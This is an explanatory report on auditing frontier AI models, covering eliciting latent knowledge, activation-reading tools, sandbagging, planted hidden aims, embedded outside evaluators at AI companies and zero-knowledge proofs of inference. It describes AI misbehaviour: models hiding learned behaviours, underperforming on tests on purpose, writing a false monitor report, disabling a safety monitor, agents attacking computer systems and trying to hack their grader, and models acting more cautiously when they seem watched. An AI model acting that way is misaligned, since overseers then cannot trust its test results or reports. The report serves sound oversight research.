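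Auditors may need access to a model's internals because the model can contain information that never appears in its output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), explain this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a thought experiment about a vault.

An AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will show if it carries out a given plan. People choose a plan whose predicted footage looks good. Under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras, so the footage still shows the diamond in place. To predict this footage, the system has to account for the tampering, so it contains the information that would change people's decision, but they can't see it in the predicted footage.

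An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an additional part of the system that reads its internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People reward the reporter for answers they believe are right. Christiano and colleagues object that a reporter could earn these rewards either by reporting what the system has worked out or by predicting what a person watching the footage would believe.

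| What happens | What the cameras show | Reporter that uses the system's knowledge | Reporter that predicts a person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief takes it | Empty stand | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the cameras | Diamond | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The two reporters agree whenever the cameras are accurate, so training on those cases doesn't favor the honest one. If the training data accidentally includes cases with tampering, people will mark the honest answer wrong and reward the other. Lang and colleagues' evaluator, who saw only an incomplete log, rewarded hidden errors for the same reason. Extra cameras would help until the system considered a plan that fooled those too.

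ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to check the system without asking it anything. In cases where researchers are confident that the diamond is safe, they would study why the system predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. If the system makes the same prediction in a new case for a different internal reason, they would investigate. This could expose tampering without anyone translating the system's internal activity into words. But harmless changes, such as a new lamp in the vault, might also trigger an investigation.

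Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit their behaviours, the models often described those behaviours when asked. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had some knowledge of what they had learned to do. As with the vault, an auditor who reads only the replies depends on the model to disclose that knowledge.

### Reading internal activity

While a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. An auditor with white-box access can see all of them, but like Joel, she has more information than she can interpret.

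Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that turns activations into text. It uses two copies of the model:

1. The first copy receives an activation and describes it in words.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

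If the description leaves out important information, the second copy can't reconstruct the numbers well. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could contain a false sentence and still be rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions showed that the model sometimes treated a conversation as a test without saying so, which an auditor could not have learned from its replies. Agents with the tool were also better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to that model's training data. These findings are more encouraging for white-box auditing than the AuditBench results.

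Researchers have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, but now concentrates on safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

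Anthropic made the change partly because reading a model's output may become less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

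Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), researchers have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring techniques work, and some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

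### Ability can be hidden but not faked

A model might behave differently when it recognizes a test, which affects how much an auditor can conclude from the result. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses this using the economics of hidden information that Arrow helped to develop. In this theory, a system can pretend to be less capable than it is by doing badly on purpose, but it can't pretend to be more capable, because it couldn't do the task.

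A passed test of ability is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose 30 out of 100 models have a dangerous skill. If half of those 30 hide it, 15 models pass the test and 85 fail. Every model that passed has the skill, but so do 15 (18%) of the 85 that failed. If all 30 hid the skill, all 100 models would fail and auditors would learn nothing from the results.

The rule that nobody can fake a pass holds only if the test is well designed. A model may pass because the answers were in its training data, and Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying problem. White-box access also helps auditors find hidden abilities, because they can train the model further on a task and see whether the skill emerges. Queries alone may not reveal these abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing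 game in which auditors with black-box access couldn't identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

Tests of good behaviour have the opposite asymmetry. Passing one is only weak evidence that a model is harmless, because a model with a bad aim can behave well while an auditor is watching. Bowman's conclusion about the model that disabled the safety monitor was therefore much better supported than his conclusion that the other two were harmless.

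Bergemann and colleagues also ask when developers can use tests to decide how much freedom to give a system. Tests work very well if more capable systems have aims closer to the developer's, because only the systems the developer wants to give wider permissions can pass the test for them. If more capable systems have aims further from the developer's, the developer would want to restrict the ones that pass, which gives them a reason to fail. The best policy is then to give every system the same permissions whatever its results. The theory is deliberately simple, and nobody knows which case better describes future systems.

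### Planted aims and unplanned ones

Auditors of a commercial model look for aims that nobody meant to create. Researchers plant aims so that they know the right answer, but planting can make an aim easier to find. Training a model on one narrow subject changes a small part of its internal activity, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent used those changes to infer the subject of the training. An aim that developed gradually over the whole of training might not cause such concentrated changes. The training data also would not contain documents describing the aim, whereas the data in the 2025 game did.

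Planting a behaviour can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 smaller AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have missed very little. The paper's new auditing method worked on all seven models that passed, but that is little evidence of how it would perform on fainter behaviours, because the check had removed them.

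Planted aims may be harder to find than accidental ones in one respect, because researchers deliberately train these models not to admit what they have learned. A model that picked up a bad habit by accident might describe it to anyone who asked, though this would be less likely if ordinary training happened to reward concealment, as it does in Lang and colleagues' theory.

Audits sometimes find problems that nobody planted. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, one of the two supposedly harmless models wrote a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Bowman noticed this, and it was one reason he didn't rule out sabotage. But there is no list of unplanned problems to check against, so he couldn't know how many others he had missed.

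## Outside auditors at frontier AI companies

Bowman could audit the five models because he worked at the company that had trained them. Most people who want to know whether a company's models are safe don't work there, so they can examine only what the company releases. In 2025 and 2026, some frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, let a few outsiders see much more.

### What stays inside the company

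Anyone can put questions to a released model, but outsiders usually can't test one that a company uses only internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such a model can still do harm. Companies publish test results, but seldom in enough detail for a reader to know the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Without the training records, a reader also can't tell whether a model did well on a safety test because it is safe or because training taught it to do well on that test.

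Incidents can stay hidden too. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. Less severe incidents have happened across the industry, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). A company that is attacked can report it, but if an agent misbehaves only on its maker's own computers, outsiders depend on the maker to tell them.

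Anthropic says it keeps some of this information secret because releasing it could help malicious people and because it is commercially sensitive. The company publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

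Most people couldn't interpret the missing material if they had it, so the public has both Marta's problem and Joel's. An auditor can examine and interpret the evidence on the public's behalf, but the public then has to trust the auditor, much as CK had to trust the official who examined the credit agency's secrets.

### Reviews of a company's own risk report

Anthropic writes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Since 2025 it has asked METR, a donation-funded nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to review some of these reports. For the first review, METR read both the full draft and the redacted version, and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic revised its report several times as a result. METR did not expect this process to work if a developer tried to game it.

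A later review by METR (2026) found faults in an Anthropic report. In the report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few participants and too few answer choices. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

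METR would probably have disagreed with the risk report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public accounts of the model automating an important field. Readers of the report could not have found the miscounted answer themselves, because Anthropic had published only a summary of the survey.

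METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models wrote before answering. The companies removed some information from the published report, but METR stated that none of it was important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

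### Evaluators with desks in the building

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. This was the first step in a plan to slow AI development, since companies that promise to slow down need a way to show that they have. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the step immediately.

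Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as one of the evaluators in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's staff will test models and safeguards, observe models during training and speak directly to employees. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had also started. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

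Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. But under Amodei's proposal, the company can remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, though not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Three weeks after the announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed more clearly how much these exceptions could cover. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table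 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement with its host, which is some evidence that its right to publish is real. But readers can't work out who is right about the threshold without the missing evidence. Even people who had seen that evidence were unsure, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

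Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching and later worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attacks, had argued for a stricter standard in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that other scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. Evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as they can, which would also let outsiders tell careful evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra expects some redactions, but an assessment that leaves out most of its best evidence falls well short of this standard.

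### What governments ask for

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the companies agreed to deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

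The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company can meet the December commitment by signing a contract. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts on time may at first have little to measure the company against, and will later measure it against standards the company set for itself.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents from a model's provider. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the source code. It can restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is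 higher. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to examine every model, and the Commission must protect the trade secrets it sees.

According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks. The developers write these documents themselves. Anthropic proposes a federal law that would also require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

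| Arrangement | What outside evaluators see | Who pays them | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Unredacted reports and, since October 2026, much of what an employee sees | METR's donors | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Anthropic | No agreed standard yet |
| White House accord | The deadlines don't specify | The company that hires them | The deadlines don't specify |
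| EU AI Act | Documents and, if necessary, the model | The Commission | The Commission, without trade secrets |
| California and New York | The laws require no outside evaluator | Nobody | The company |

### When the audited company pays

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

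Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but the managers responsible for this contract may still not want to upset a client that is also an important supplier.

Financial auditors have long had this conflict, because companies pay the accountants who check their books. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work.

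The companies still pay their auditors, and PCAOB inspectors still find that many audits fall short. In 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These figures probably overstate the problem, because inspectors pick many of the riskier audits. But they show that auditors often sign opinions without enough checking, even in a profession with detailed rules and a century of practice.

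An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. Factories there hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of the factories. For these factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and the auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

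The researchers changed all the rules together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the payment method mattered by itself. The repeated measurements may have mattered a great deal. They would be harder to copy at an AI company, because no instrument can measure the risk of a catastrophe the way a second auditor can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. Cotra points out that companies' claims about such risks are usually too vague to prove or disprove.

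Brundage and colleagues propose several protections modelled on those in finance. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, and people would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. An "auditor of auditors", like the PCAOB, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain business from the proposal.

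Besides money, personal ties could threaten auditors' independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to befriend staff and then find it hard to criticize them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Edwards also expects companies to decide on redactions for political and commercial reasons, despite Amodei's promise not to suppress unfavourable findings.

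Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic even before its staff began working inside the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with banks, because a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

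METR's critical reviews in May and November 2026 suggest that it was still willing to offend Anthropic. But it published the first before its team moved into Anthropic's building and the second only three weeks after Anthropic announced the move, so neither shows how evaluators will behave after years in the same building.

### How much confidence an audit can give

An audit can range from a few tests on a public model to months of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell how much to trust an audit's conclusion.

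At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system's properties. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

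Today's audits are therefore much better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception. METR, for example, discovered the miscounted survey answer through material that Anthropic had given it. A company that wanted to hide a dangerous test result could leave it out of the material it shares with auditors.

An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They suggest combining occasional deep audits with extra reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between.

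Chiodo thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. An employee who knows which 20 documents matter can save the auditor months, but the auditor then depends on that employee's choice. Embedding evaluators in the company helps because they can compare answers from many employees. But Chiodo and Edwards worry that the same daily contact could lead to capture, so a company can't easily give auditors the benefit without the risk.

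Auditors are also scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since nobody can audit work they don't understand. METR's six people at Anthropic can't cover every role at a frontier company. They can study the most important questions closely, as METR did with the speed-up of AI research, but the rest of the company's work goes unexamined.

### Models that recognize whom they are talking to

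Models may also behave differently for auditors than for ordinary users. In August 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported giving frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. When the user appeared to work at an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko.

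As in Bowman's audit, an average can hide the few conversations that matter most. If a model is more careful with people who seem to work at an AI company, embedded evaluators, who use company equipment and internal tools, could be among the least likely to see its worst behavior. The model may have learned that experts expect longer and more critical answers, and Transluce didn't show that models behave better in order to pass an audit. Whatever the reason, the auditor's test would be a poor guide to what other users get.

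The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this recognition is no longer visible in newer models, and that researchers don't really know how to solve the problem. Chiodo proposes examining samples of a model's work from times when it doesn't appear to expect scrutiny. Steinhardt objects that random samples of past conversations don't help auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, so auditors could use samples to learn how a model usually behaves and deliberate tests to explore situations that haven't yet come up.

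### Proof without disclosure

Each auditor with deep access is another place where secrets could leak. METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believed they got no sensitive information but considered both incidents near-misses.

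Cryptographers have developed a way to confirm some claims without showing the auditor any secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The sudoku that Joel checked earlier shows how this can work. Suppose Anna wants to convince him that she has solved a puzzle without giving away the solution:

1. Anna secretly swaps the digits around, for example by turning every 1 into a 7 and every 2 into a 4, and puts each square's new digit in a sealed envelope.
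2. Joel picks one row, column or box at random, or else picks the squares that held the printed clues.
3. Anna opens only those envelopes. If Joel picked a row, column or box, he checks that it contains nine different digits. If he picked the clues, he checks that squares with the same printed digit still match and that squares with different digits still differ.
4. They repeat this with a new secret swap each time.

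Joel learns nothing about the solution, because the digits he sees have been swapped at random. He can pick any of 28 things (nine rows, nine columns, nine boxes and the clues), and if Anna has no solution, at least one of them will expose her, so she survives each round with a probability of at most 27/28. Over 83 rounds, Joel would catch her at least 95% of the time, and more rounds can make him as certain as he likes.

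Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to language models. Its prototype, FlashProve, lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given reply. A customer could detect that someone had secretly substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify that companies are keeping agreed limits on AI development.

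The proofs take 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing the reply, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proving only a random sample would take much less computing than proving every reply. Suppose a company sends a million replies of similar length and secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of them. An auditor who afterwards picks 300 replies at random and asks for proofs has a 95% chance of including at least one from the cheaper model. The 300 proofs would take as much computing as 21,000 to 28,500 ordinary replies, or 2% to 3% of the computing used to produce all million.

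Secure hardware is an alternative that needs less computing power. Some chips can run a program in a sealed-off area that the machine's owner can't inspect, at close to normal speed, and then produce a signed record of which program ran. An auditor could run secret tests on a secret model inside such a chip and receive the results without seeing the model or showing the company the tests. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protection by physically tampering with the machine, which an AI company that owns its data centre can also do.

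Both methods confirm facts about a particular computation. They can show that the model that answered a customer is the one auditors tested, but not that the model is safe or that its answer is correct. On their own, they also can't rule out that the company is running another model on machines it didn't declare. To rule that out, an auditor would have to account for all the company's computing power.

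### What the audit tells Marta

Suppose Marta's bank assesses loans with software built on a frontier model, and the model's maker has passed every audit described above. Marta can be more confident that the maker tests its models as it promised and that the model doesn't have an obvious hidden aim. A FlashProve-style proof could also show that the audited model, not a cheaper one, recommended today's refusal.

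She can't tell from any of this whether the applicant deserves the loan. That depends on the applicant's file, the bank's lending rules and its instructions to the model, none of which auditors at the frontier company would have seen. The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are about catastrophes, so they don't cover the accuracy of loan decisions either.

An audit of the bank's own system would be more useful to Marta. If it found that 3% of refusals were wrong, and she handled 200 refusals a year, she would know to expect about six mistakes. She would know that they were worth looking for, and that she should look much harder if the figure were 30%. But she wouldn't know which refusals were wrong, and if she approved every recommendation, she would confirm all the mistaken ones.

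The figure could also go out of date without Marta noticing, just as most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment didn't notice that the AI's advertised accuracy had gone out of date. She still needs the file to judge today's refusal.
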